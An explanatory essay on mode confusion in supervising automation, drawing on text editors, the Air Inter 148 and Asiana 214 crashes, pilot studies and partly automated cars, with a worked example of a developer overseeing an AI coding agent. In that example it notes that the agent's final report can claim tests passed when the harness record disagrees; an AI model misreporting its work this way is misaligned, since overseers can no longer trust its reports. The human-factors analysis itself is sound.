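# Mode confusion in the human oversight of AI agents, and whether transparency tests can reveal it before deployment

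## Modes, supervisors and the meanings of transparency

Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which mode of an automated system is active, or about what that mode does. Researchers know it best from airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars, but it can also affect anyone who hands work to an AI agent, a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, a browser or email. A supervisor has to know the system's state to judge what it will do next and what it has left for a person to do. Developers would like to find out before release whether people will misjudge that state. The cheapest way is to ask test users how clear the interface seems, but it is uncertain how much their answers reveal.

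Typing with caps lock on is a small everyday case of mode confusion. Someone types a sentence while looking at the keyboard, then looks up and finds it in capitals. The typist pressed the usual keys, but they produced capitals because of a state the typist had set earlier, perhaps by accident, and did not know about.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input and what it does by itself. Caps lock affects only the response to input, since a keyboard does nothing until someone presses a key. A car's cruise control affects both, because it changes what the pedals do and holds the speed by itself.

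In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people had done something they did not intend. He attributed mode errors to misreading the situation. The person forms a sensible intention and carries it out competently, but for a situation other than the actual one. Most of his examples came from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage. Norman (1980) had already suspected, in *Errors in Human Performance*, that mode errors were more likely with computers than elsewhere.

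The obvious remedy for mode errors was better feedback. In 1986 Andrew Monk cut them by a third by giving each keystroke a sound that depended on the mode. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, found almost no other work on the question and ran their own experiment with vi. In this text editor, the letter keys move the cursor in one mode and type letters in the other. Twelve experts and twelve novices inserted a word at marked places in a document while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds. They switched modes either with a key or by holding down a foot pedal, and in some conditions the whole screen turned dark pink during text entry. Both the pedal and the colour reduced mode errors, but the pedal had a larger effect, accounting for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in errors compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the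 colour. The pedal also helped people get back to work faster after an interruption, while the colour did not. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people keep track of a mode more easily when they hold it in place themselves than when the system holds it for them.

Mode confusion is a person's false belief about which mode a system is in. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the person believed was active. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. An interface has state opacity when it leaves the user unable to tell the system's current state.

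Mode confusion, mode error, surprise and opacity often occur together, but they need not. A typist who wrongly believes caps lock is off and types only digits is confused but makes no error, because the digit keys work the same either way. If the typist then writes a sentence and posts it without looking up, there is an error, but no surprise until someone points out the capitals. Surprise can also occur without confusion, as when a word processor crashes on someone who had every mode right. Opacity does not always cause confusion either. Ordinary vi had no explicit mode indicator, and many of the experts in the pedal experiment said they were used to keeping track of the mode in their heads. A visible indicator does not guarantee a true belief, since many keyboards have a caps lock light that a typist can easily ignore. The only link that holds by definition is that a mode error requires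 a false belief about the mode. That belief may last only for a keystroke, because people who would name the mode correctly if asked can still type from habit.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, the person sets goals and monitors while the machine acts, whereas a typist operates the keyboard directly. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, Bhaskara (2017) describes a loop in which the human watches what the agent does, receives feedback and gives commands for what should happen next. Norman noted the shift from operating to supervising in 1980, when he wrote that pilots were "not so much piloting as managing".

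This makes mode confusion more dangerous. With a simple device, a false belief about its mode does no harm until the person acts on it, but a machine that acts by itself can do harm while its supervisor wrongly believes there is nothing to do.

It also matters how the mode changed. A person who changes it on purpose, by pressing caps lock or setting the cruise control, has the memory of doing so as a reminder. If the machine changes it alone, as when an autopilot reaches its target altitude and goes from climbing to level flight, the supervisor has to notice the change or have expected it. The mode may also change as a side effect of another command. In an example from Sellen and colleagues, an Apple Macintosh user clicks on a file to select it. Typing had little effect before the click, but may now rename the file. Side effects are awkward because the user remembers giving a command, but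 for something else.

In the influential paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and operators stop checking properly after a long stretch of acceptable running. Taking over is also hard because manual skill and knowledge of the process decay without use, and a picture of the plant's current state takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. The company also asks the operator to judge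 whether the machine is doing the job well, even though it installed the machine because the machine does the job better than the operator.

An operator who stops checking after months of smooth running is complacent rather than confused about the mode. For example, a developer may know that an agent can delete files without asking, yet not look at what it deletes. Mode confusion can occur even when a developer watches every line on the screen, because no line shows the mode. Deliberate misuse is also distinct from mode confusion. A driver who knows that the car needs watching but reads a book anyway has no false belief for a clearer display to correct.

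The evidence does not always separate complacency from mode confusion. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay that applies Bainbridge's points to AI, cites studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control responded more slowly to hazards, and treats this as complacency. A slow response alone cannot show whether the driver wasn't looking, or was looking but believed the car would brake. Complacency also contributes to mode confusion, since a person who has stopped checking will miss the next change of mode.

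### An AI agent at work

The language model inside an AI agent produces text and cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does these things by running the model's tools. It also enforces the model's permissions and manages its memory.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix invoices that come out wrong for customers with a discount, and to leave the database alone. The harness sends the model this message along with standing instructions (some from the agent's maker, some from a file in the project), a list of the available tools and whatever it has kept of the earlier conversation. The model returns a request to read a file. The harness checks the request against the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Reading typically needs no approval, so the harness reads the file and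 sends the contents to the model, which returns its next request.

This cycle repeats, perhaps for an hour. When the model requests an edit to the invoice code, a harness in a cautious permission mode stops and shows the developer the proposed change, with buttons to allow or refuse it. One button may allow this edit and every later edit in the session. A developer who clicks it to get on with the work also changes the permission mode as a side effect, much as the Macintosh user did by selecting a file. The model then requests a test run, receives the output and requests another edit. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, on a long task the harness may replace older messages with a summary, which may omit the sentence about the database. When the model eventually returns a message with no tool request, the harness treats the task as finished and displays the message,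 a report that the bug is gone and the tests pass.

The report is also text that the model generated, and it can disagree with the harness's separate record of which commands ran and with what result. The oversight interface is everything through which the developer sees what the agent is doing and can approve, correct or stop it. It consists of the running messages, the approval buttons, the permission mode label, the stop key and the final report. A supervisor may need to learn several states from this interface.

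| State | What depends on it | How the developer might be wrong about it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Which actions go ahead without approval | Expects a question before each edit, having already allowed them all |
| Current goal | What the agent works on next | Thinks the agent is still on the discount bug when it has begun rewriting the tests |
| Instructions still in force | What the agent avoids or insists on | Relies on the sentence about the database after the summary has dropped it |
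| Tools in use | What the agent can reach and change | Thinks it is working on a copy when it has a connection to the live system |
| Work finished | What remains for the person | Takes the report as proof that the tests ran |

Permission mode is clearly a mode, because when the model requests a file edit, the harness asks the developer for approval under one setting and makes the edit under another. The goal, the instructions and the tools also fit the definition, because the same message from the developer can lead to different actions depending on them. The goal and the instructions are harder to display, though. The harness can look up its own permission setting, but an instruction can be in the text the model receives and still have no effect on what the model does. Whether the work is finished is less clearly a mode, but it determines what the agent will still do on its own, and a developer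 who is wrong about this may ship broken code.

### What transparency can mean

People use the word "transparency" in at least three senses: the information an interface displays, the understanding its users report, and the understanding they demonstrate. These senses are easily confused. Bhaskara's review defines transparency as an operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intentions, but in the five studies it covers, the experimenters varied transparency by changing how much information the screen showed.

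*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the best-developed scheme for what to display, a model with three levels. The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends them and projects what they will do next. As Bhaskara describes the model, Level 1 gives the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 gives its reasoning, including the constraints and risks that bear on a decision. Level 3 gives its projections of the likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain these are. For the coding agent, Level 1 would include the file it is editing, Level 2 why it places the fault in the discount calculation, and Level 3 what else the edit might break. Chen and colleagues allowed that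 when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough.

Showing supervisors more information does not reliably improve their understanding. In one of the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, people supervising unmanned vehicles had to accept or reject an agent's recommended plan. Adding the agent's reasoning to the bare plan raised correct acceptance by 11 per cent, and adding its uncertainty as well raised it by only 2 more. In other experiments, extra information made performance worse. The single study that tested situation awareness found a gain from showing reasoning and predicted outcomes, but no gain once the display also included uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues are more positive about their own experiments, reporting that task performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. The two accounts are partly about different things, since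 a person can perform better by following a good recommendation without understanding the agent any better.

Reported and demonstrated understanding both describe the person, but researchers test them differently. A subjective transparency test measures reported understanding with a questionnaire in which people rate how well an interface lets them see, understand or predict a system. An objective understanding test measures demonstrated understanding by comparing people's answers about the system's state with its true state. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues reviewed 103 publications in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (2021) and found that most studies tended to use subjective and objective methods together. A later measure, functional transparency, combines how correctly and how quickly people understand an interface.

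Ratings are an unreliable test for mode confusion because a person who has a false belief about the mode does not experience it as false. For example, two developers might be using an agent whose edits no longer need approval. One is sure that they still do, while the other suspects that they don't but is unsure. If asked whether the interface makes the agent's state clear, the first may well give it a high rating and the second a low one. A questionnaire can detect doubt, which is useful, but it may miss confident error, which is more dangerous.

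The vi experiment offers a mild precedent. The pedal reduced mode errors for both experts and novices, yet five of the eleven experts whose preferences Sellen and colleagues could classify preferred the keyboard. This is only suggestive, because preferring an interface is not the same as feeling that you understand it, and the experts' years of habit may have influenced their preferences.

Objective tests can also miss mode confusion, because their questions draw attention to the mode. A developer who correctly answers "does the agent need your approval to edit files?" in a test might not have thought about the permission mode an hour into a real task.

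## Airline pilots who misread their autopilots

An airliner's autopilot has separate modes for following a heading, holding an altitude, descending at a set rate and other tasks. Pilots change modes many times in a flight, mostly during the climb and the descent, when they are busiest. A companion system, the autothrottle, moves the engine levers and has its own modes. In two well-documented accidents, one of these systems was doing something the crew did not expect as the aircraft neared the ground. The first also shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what a pilot believed.

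### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The captain had wanted to use a different procedure but would have had to wait for departing aircraft, so he switched late to an approach to runway 05 in which the crew had to set the descent themselves. The chart gave the slope as 5.5 per cent, and in his briefing he converted this to an angle of 3.3 degrees, slightly steeper than the correct angle of about 3.15 degrees.

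The A320's autopilot let the pilot command that descent either as an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. The pilot set both values with the same knob and read them in the same small window, which showed the rate in hundreds of feet per minute.

| Vertical mode | What the window displayed | What the autopilot did | Height lost per minute at 137 knots |
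|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | Descended at 3.3 degrees | About 800 feet |
| Vertical speed | -33 | Descended at 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet |

The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. An aircraft approaching at 137 knots covers about 13,900 feet a minute. On a 3.3-degree path, whose tangent is 0.0577, it should lose about 800 feet a minute. A rate of 3,300 feet a minute is about four times as much, and at 137 knots it requires a path steeper than 13 degrees. The actual aircraft was flying faster, so its path was nearer 11 degrees.

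A single button switched the autopilot between two modes, one combining vertical speed with heading and the other combining flight path angle with track over the ground. Air Inter's procedures called for the flight path angle mode before the turn back towards the airport, but the controller was giving the captain headings to fly. The Commission of Investigation thought the captain might have delayed switching modes to make those headings easier to follow.

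The descent began at the right place, just over 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. The needle for vertical speed soon reached the end of its scale, turned amber and stayed there. But the turn had brought the aircraft inside the approach line, and both pilots were busy getting back onto it. When the captain noticed that the speed was rising, he extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not its cause. About 40 seconds into the descent he said they would have to watch that it didn't descend, and the co-pilot interrupted to say they were reaching the approach line. Fifteen seconds later an automatic voice called out "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground, and within about a second the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

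The flight recorder did not store the values the crew had selected or several of the autopilot's modes, so the investigators drew a tree of every cause they could think of and ruled out its branches one by one. They concluded from the aircraft's movements that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. They could not establish why the captain had dialled 33, and left three hypotheses open.

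In the first explanation, the pilot wrongly believed he was in angle mode because he had forgotten to press the mode button or had pressed a similar one that switches the altitude display between feet and metres. In the second, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. The Commission of Investigation rated both explanations "quite probable" and the third, an equipment fault, "not very probable".

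Only the first hypothesis is straightforwardly mode confusion. A captain who knows the mode but dials the wrong number has no false belief about the mode. One version of the third hypothesis would also count, in which he pressed the right button but it failed to work, leaving him wrong about the mode through no fault of his own. Mode confusion is therefore officially one of two likely explanations for Air Inter 148, although the accident is often used as the standard example of it.

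Each of the three explains how the steep descent began, but not why two pilots let it continue for most of a minute. *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds that the pilots had never flown together, communicated poorly and left out several required calls. Air Inter had also not fitted its aircraft with ground-proximity warning systems, which French rules did not require.

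### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by the Korean airline Asiana struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary on an aviation safety site, describes an aircraft that was too high as it approached the runway. The controller had asked the crew to keep up 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and they had not descended fast enough. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the height they would need if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already lower than that, so it began to climb.

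The pilot reacted sensibly to the climb by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the thrust levers back to idle and pushing the nose down. Pulling the levers back also switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. The engines stayed at idle while the aircraft slowed. Three pilots could have seen the change to HOLD on the display, but none of them noted it, according to the NTSB's summary as reproduced by SKYbrary.

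HOLD exists for convenience. Cox, who led the operational side of the NTSB's investigation, explains that on older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle before they could briefly adjust the thrust. On newer ones, the autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and stops controlling the thrust. This saves the pilot a step, but taking that step deliberately would have reminded the pilot that the autothrottle had stopped doing so.

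The crew had one more chance to regain automatic speed control, apparently without knowing it. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that indicates how to steer. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors returns the autothrottle to the mode that holds speed. NTSB staff found that the two were never off at the same time, because the crew switched them at different moments. Some pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and one back on, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the effect on the autothrottle. At 500 feet, by which point Asiana's procedures required a stable approach, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines idling. At 90 feet, with the speed down to 110 knots, the monitoring pilot said "speed" and added thrust, but it was too late to prevent the crash.

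The crew's beliefs are clearer here than at Strasbourg because all the pilots survived. GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report, gives Asiana's account that the pilots "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land. The airline also argued that the system should have kept protecting the speed after entering HOLD. Asiana had an obvious interest in calling the belief reasonable, but the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, described much the same belief more critically. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes him as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

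The NTSB gave the probable cause as the mismanaged descent, the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", poor monitoring of speed and a late decision to abandon the landing. Mode confusion was not on that list, but the contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately and which "increased the likelihood of mode error".

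### What pilots know and don't know

Accident reports cover only crews whose flights went badly. To find out what ordinary pilots understood about the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) combined a survey, observations of training and a simulator study. Pilots use this system of computers, panels and displays to program and control automatic flight.

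The survey went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15 per cent) replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience with similar cockpits seemed to help. Of the pilots new to them, 54 per cent reported gaps in their understanding, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown one before, though the second group had only 19 pilots. Because the response rate was low, pilots with problems to report may well be overrepresented.

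In one report, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left 31,000 feet in the computer. When it was time to descend, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. The computer then made up for the delay by descending at 6,000 feet a minute. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a pilot asks for a climb too steep to maintain a safe speed, the system switches from vertical speed mode to another mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply without further pilot input.

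Sarter and Woods, following up an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, group such incidents under the three questions he had heard most often in automated cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" They saw the same difficulties when they watched ten crews train for the 737-300. Pilots quickly learned recipes for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge when asked about aborting a take-off.

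The simulator study used a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, designed around trouble spots found earlier. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time, 14 with experience of the aircraft and six about to finish their training. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, and asked the pilot questions during quiet stretches. Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

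The clearest case was a take-off abandoned at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the levers towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. The other four did, though one of them could not say why it was necessary. Pilots may also have to leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked onto the runway's signals, for example to avoid another aircraft. When asked how to do this, seven knew no way and only three knew all three ways.

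The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so these figures are not error rates for everyday flying. Describing an abandoned take-off is also different from carrying one out. Some pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them back.

One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots, especially experienced ones, had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than the researchers had expected from the survey answers. Sarter and Woods took this as "some indication" that pilots overrate their understanding, but the evidence is only suggestive because they did not compare each pilot's confidence with the same pilot's score. Overconfidence would fit the way pilots use the system, since they can get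 by for years on a few familiar methods and seldom face situations that would expose a gap.

### Looking at the mode display

The display in front of each pilot includes a row of short labels showing the active modes, so in principle any pilot who looks can see them. In the simulator study, Sarter and Woods made the guidance signal for the descent fail during the final approach, which removed its indications from that display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they seemed to be looking straight at the place where the indications had been. The researchers did not time this precisely, and they judged by eye where the pilots were looking.

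Later researchers used eye trackers. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an hour-long simulator scenario. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode after selecting it, or to notice when the automation changed one itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews in *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006) and found that crews looked at and called out mode changes much less consistently than their procedures required.

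Pilots who do not look at the mode label may still know the mode, because they have just pressed a button or can see the altitude settling at the right figure. It matters more for designers that pilots can also look at the label without taking it in. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, cite several studies of this "looking-but-not-seeing" as a precursor to surprises. If that is right, displaying the mode is necessary but not enough, and a record of where people looked cannot show what they understood.

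### How pilots lose track

Sarter and Woods begin their explanation with the number of modes. The 737-300 gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules, and each added to what pilots had to learn, choose between and keep track of. The system also changed modes without an immediate command, when it reached a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

Feedback is the third part of their account. The information is usually somewhere in the cockpit, but a pilot may have to combine a label on one display with a number on a panel and an entry several pages deep in a computer. The last part is the pilot's mental model, their idea of how the system behaves. This model tends to have gaps, and poor feedback lets them persist, because a pilot who never sees clearly what the automation did is unlikely to discover that the model was wrong. The gaps also make the labels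 harder to interpret. Their later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, holds designers responsible for multiplying modes without helping people keep track of them.

Later research supports much of this. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* reviewed twenty years of research and still put poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, classifies mode confusion by whether the person is wrong about which mode is active, what it is doing, or what it will do next. These categories are close to Wiener's three questions.

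Asiana 214 fits the account well. Moving the levers changed the mode as a side effect, the display marked the change with a label that three pilots missed, and the manuals had left gaps in their knowledge. Air Inter 148 fits less well, because the autopilot probably did not change its vertical mode by itself, and the captain had only two modes to tell apart. If he was confused, the ambiguous window and a step he meant to take but did not are enough to explain it.

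### Surprises that end well

Automation surprises pilots far more often than it harms anyone. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one every 110 flights at the pilots' median of 28 flights a month. Using the same survey, De Boer and Dekker report that 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and that only one led to damage. One pilot described reprogramming an approach and being surprised for "a fraction of a second" when the aircraft turned back towards the start of the approach.

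This is a fair objection to any account in which mode confusion alone causes an accident. Crews quickly caught most mix-ups between the A320's two vertical modes, and the French investigators had themselves estimated that one went unnoticed for some time around once in every 100,000 flying hours. A crash also requires something that prevents the crew from recovering, such as a mountain hidden in cloud or a speed that nobody is watching.

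Even if only a tenth of surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, an airline with 1,000 pilots can expect about 300 such events a year. The survey also counts only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so it misses false beliefs that nothing has contradicted. Most of the pilots who forgot the autothrottle in the simulator would have had nothing to report until they abandoned a take-off.

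De Boer and Dekker asked how common surprises are and compared two explanations for them. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that pilots trying to make sense of a complicated situation with incomplete knowledge ignore signs that don't fit until the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker concluded that their data fitted the second. After their latest surprise, 59 per cent of pilots trusted the system as much as before, and 89 per cent had noticed the problem without help from an alarm or a colleague. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, only 38 (21 per cent) named too much trust or complacency among its causes.

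The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because it comes from pilots' own reports, and people are poor judges of their own complacency. The pilots were also asked about the last time they were surprised, so it is unsurprising that most had noticed the event themselves. They most often blamed a system malfunction (63 per cent of cases). De Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that aircraft systems are very reliable. They may be right, but their explanation then rests mainly on rejecting the cause that pilots named most often.

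### Whether "mode confusion" explains anything

Another objection is that the term "mode confusion" only renames the error. The explanation is circular if the captain is said to have dialled 33 because he was confused about the mode, and the only evidence of his confusion is that he dialled 33. Such reasoning is attractive because, as *Perspectives on Human Error* describes, people blame erratic individuals after a failure and tend to look no further for causes. Blaming mode confusion can end an inquiry just as early as blaming pilot error, even though it sounds more scientific.

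The explanation remains circular even if, as people often reply, a mode error is as much the machine's fault as the person's. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* correctly says that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. But every system with modes meets the second condition, whether or not it misleads anyone.

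Showing that a pilot misunderstood the mode takes evidence other than the error itself. There is none for Air Inter 148, because the captain died, the cockpit recording contains no mention of the mode, and the second hypothesis explains the number in the window equally well. Later accounts have tended to present the mode error as more certain than the investigators did. The FAA's summary says they considered selection of the wrong mode "highly probable", but they called it "quite probable" and gave the rival explanation the same rating. The evidence is better for Asiana 214, because the surviving pilots could say what they had expected. It is stronger still in the simulator study, because the researchers asked pilots what the automation would do before it did it.

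The other option is to look for the fault in the design, as researchers later did by computer for the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. This can be worthwhile even when nobody can find out what the pilot was thinking. The Commission of Investigation (1993) recommended that the A320's window show the descent value in unambiguous units and that the target also appear on the main flight display. The window now adds two zeros in vertical speed mode, so a pilot who dials 33 sees "-3300". That would help a captain equally whether he had mistaken the mode or had known it and dialled the number from his briefing.

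## Drivers who misread partly automated cars

Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft before they fly passengers in it, but a driver can buy a car that steers itself and take it onto a motorway the same afternoon. That car may offer several kinds of automation, each leaving the driver with different duties.

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere without help. Private buyers can get cars up to Level 3, according to *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a paper from Germany's federal road research institute.

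| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and emergency braking at most | Drive |
| 1 | Controls speed or helps to steer | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2, hands-on | Controls speed and helps to steer | Watch the road, hands on the wheel |
| 2, hands-off | Controls speed and steers | Watch the road |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the car signals |

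Drivers can stop watching the road at Level 3, but some Level 2 systems already let them take their hands off the wheel. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may therefore be free to read, or may still be responsible for watching the road. It is hard to tell which from the ride, because the car keeps its lane and its distance at both levels. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, describe an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which switching between Levels 2 and 3 led to more mode errors than driving with Level 2 alone.

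The level can also change for reasons the driver cannot see. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists more than thirty conditions for Personal Pilot, BMW's Level 3 system. The car must be in a queue on an approved motorway, moving at under 60 km/h on a dry road, with a phone signal and enough washer fluid to clean its sensors, and the driver must not be wearing gloves.

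Assistance can also be on without steering. In this standby state, the car cannot find the lane markings, so it leaves the steering to the driver until it finds them. In the Volvo that Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson used, speed control continued when the steering help dropped out, so the car still seemed to be driving itself. Drivers also correctly remember switching the assistance on, which misleads them into thinking the car is steering.

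The word "standby" is easy to misread. *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* (Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues, 2023) uses "Stand-By" for Level 3, in which the car drives and the driver stands by.

### Losing track on the road

Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion*, had 21 people drive a Level 2 car, a Tesla Model S, on a public highway. They observed the drivers, asked them about trust and safety before and after the drive, and interviewed them at the end. The drivers trusted the car more after the drive than before it. They also switched the automation off by accident many times, mostly because they had trouble with the physical controls. Sometimes a driver then kept going, believing the car was still steering when it was only holding its speed or the automation was completely off.

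Drivers seldom discovered their mistake from the dashboard. Van der Ploeg and colleagues, who summarise the study, note that drivers often learned of it from the researchers in the car or from something odd in the way the car moved. A 51-year-old man noticed that he was having to steer, worked out that the car was not steering, and then realised that the large blue icon was missing from the display. Others found out when the car failed to slow down. Some missed a disengagement even though the car had signalled it with both a sound and a visual alert.

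One observed drive by each of 21 people is too little to show how often mode confusion occurs in everyday driving, and Wilson and colleagues say only that it happens "sometimes". The accidental disengagements came early in the drives, so practice may prevent many of them, though apparently not all. Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the three-level transparency model, kept a record of six months of driving her own Model S, and mode confusion was the problem she had most often. The lever for the automation was directly below the one for the indicators, and several times the car sped up when she had meant to change lanes. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, none of the confusion in these road studies led to a dangerous event.

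When asked in general terms, drivers report little trouble knowing whether the automation is on. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, surveyed Level 2 drivers online. The drivers' average agreement with a statement that they always knew when the automation was on was 4.42 out of 5. This doesn't contradict the road studies, because Wilson's drivers would also have said they knew until someone corrected them.

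### Hands-off and Level 3 cars

Newer studies also cover higher levels of automation. Kim and colleagues simulated Level 2 and Level 3 in a Volvo, which 16 drivers used on a city highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. Participants operated Level 2 themselves, while in Level 3 a researcher hidden in the back seat drove.

| What the researchers saw | Times |
|---|---|
| Driver switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 |
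| Driver tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 |
| Driver took hands off, or nearly off, the wheel in Level 2 | 11 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 |
| Driver was unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 |

Five of the 16 drivers accounted for all the hands-off driving in Level 2, although a researcher had explained the rules beforehand. Kim and colleagues suggest that these drivers may not have understood the instructions, may have been testing the car (twice their hands hovered beside the wheel), or may have thought they were in Level 3. Only the last would be a mistake about which mode was active. The drivers who held the wheel in Level 3 did no harm, but one of them said they were still "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems".

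After Level 3 the car always went back to manual driving, which was an arbitrary rule. Two of the three drivers who were unsure at that point had reasonably expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. All three cases came at a driver's first handover, so a little experience seems to have helped here too.

The TNO researchers tested a BMW 740d, which has both hands-off Level 2 and Level 3, on roads around Düsseldorf. They had concluded from the manual that the car would switch from hands-on to hands-off driving by itself once conditions allowed. Instead, the dashboard displayed "Assist plus ready", and the hands-off mode began only when the driver let go of the wheel. A driver who misread the display and thought the mode was already running would also let go.

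The handover from Level 3 went worse. On one run, the queue ahead sped off seconds after Personal Pilot had started, and the car signalled the driver to take over. He floored the accelerator, but it had no effect because his hands were only touching the wheel. In Level 3 the accelerator works only if the driver is gripping the wheel, a condition set by the international rules for such systems. He believed he had taken control, but the car was still in Level 3 and falling behind the traffic. On another run, the display read "Personal Pilot ending soon", with no countdown, and then the car suddenly signalled the driver to take over. That driver coped, but happened to be watching the road.

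These are anecdotes from researchers who were looking for problems in a single car, and other drivers in the same tests took over without difficulty. They show that people who have read the manual closely can make such mistakes.

### What a better display can do

If drivers misread the dashboard, the natural remedy is a clearer one. For *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control* (2025), Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft collected 23 displays from 20 car brands. Some makers showed active assistance in green and others in blue or white, so what a driver learns in one car may not apply in another. The researchers then drew plain versions, combining three pictures for speed control, five for steering, and three options for the hands (an icon with text, an icon alone, or nothing) into 45 displays.

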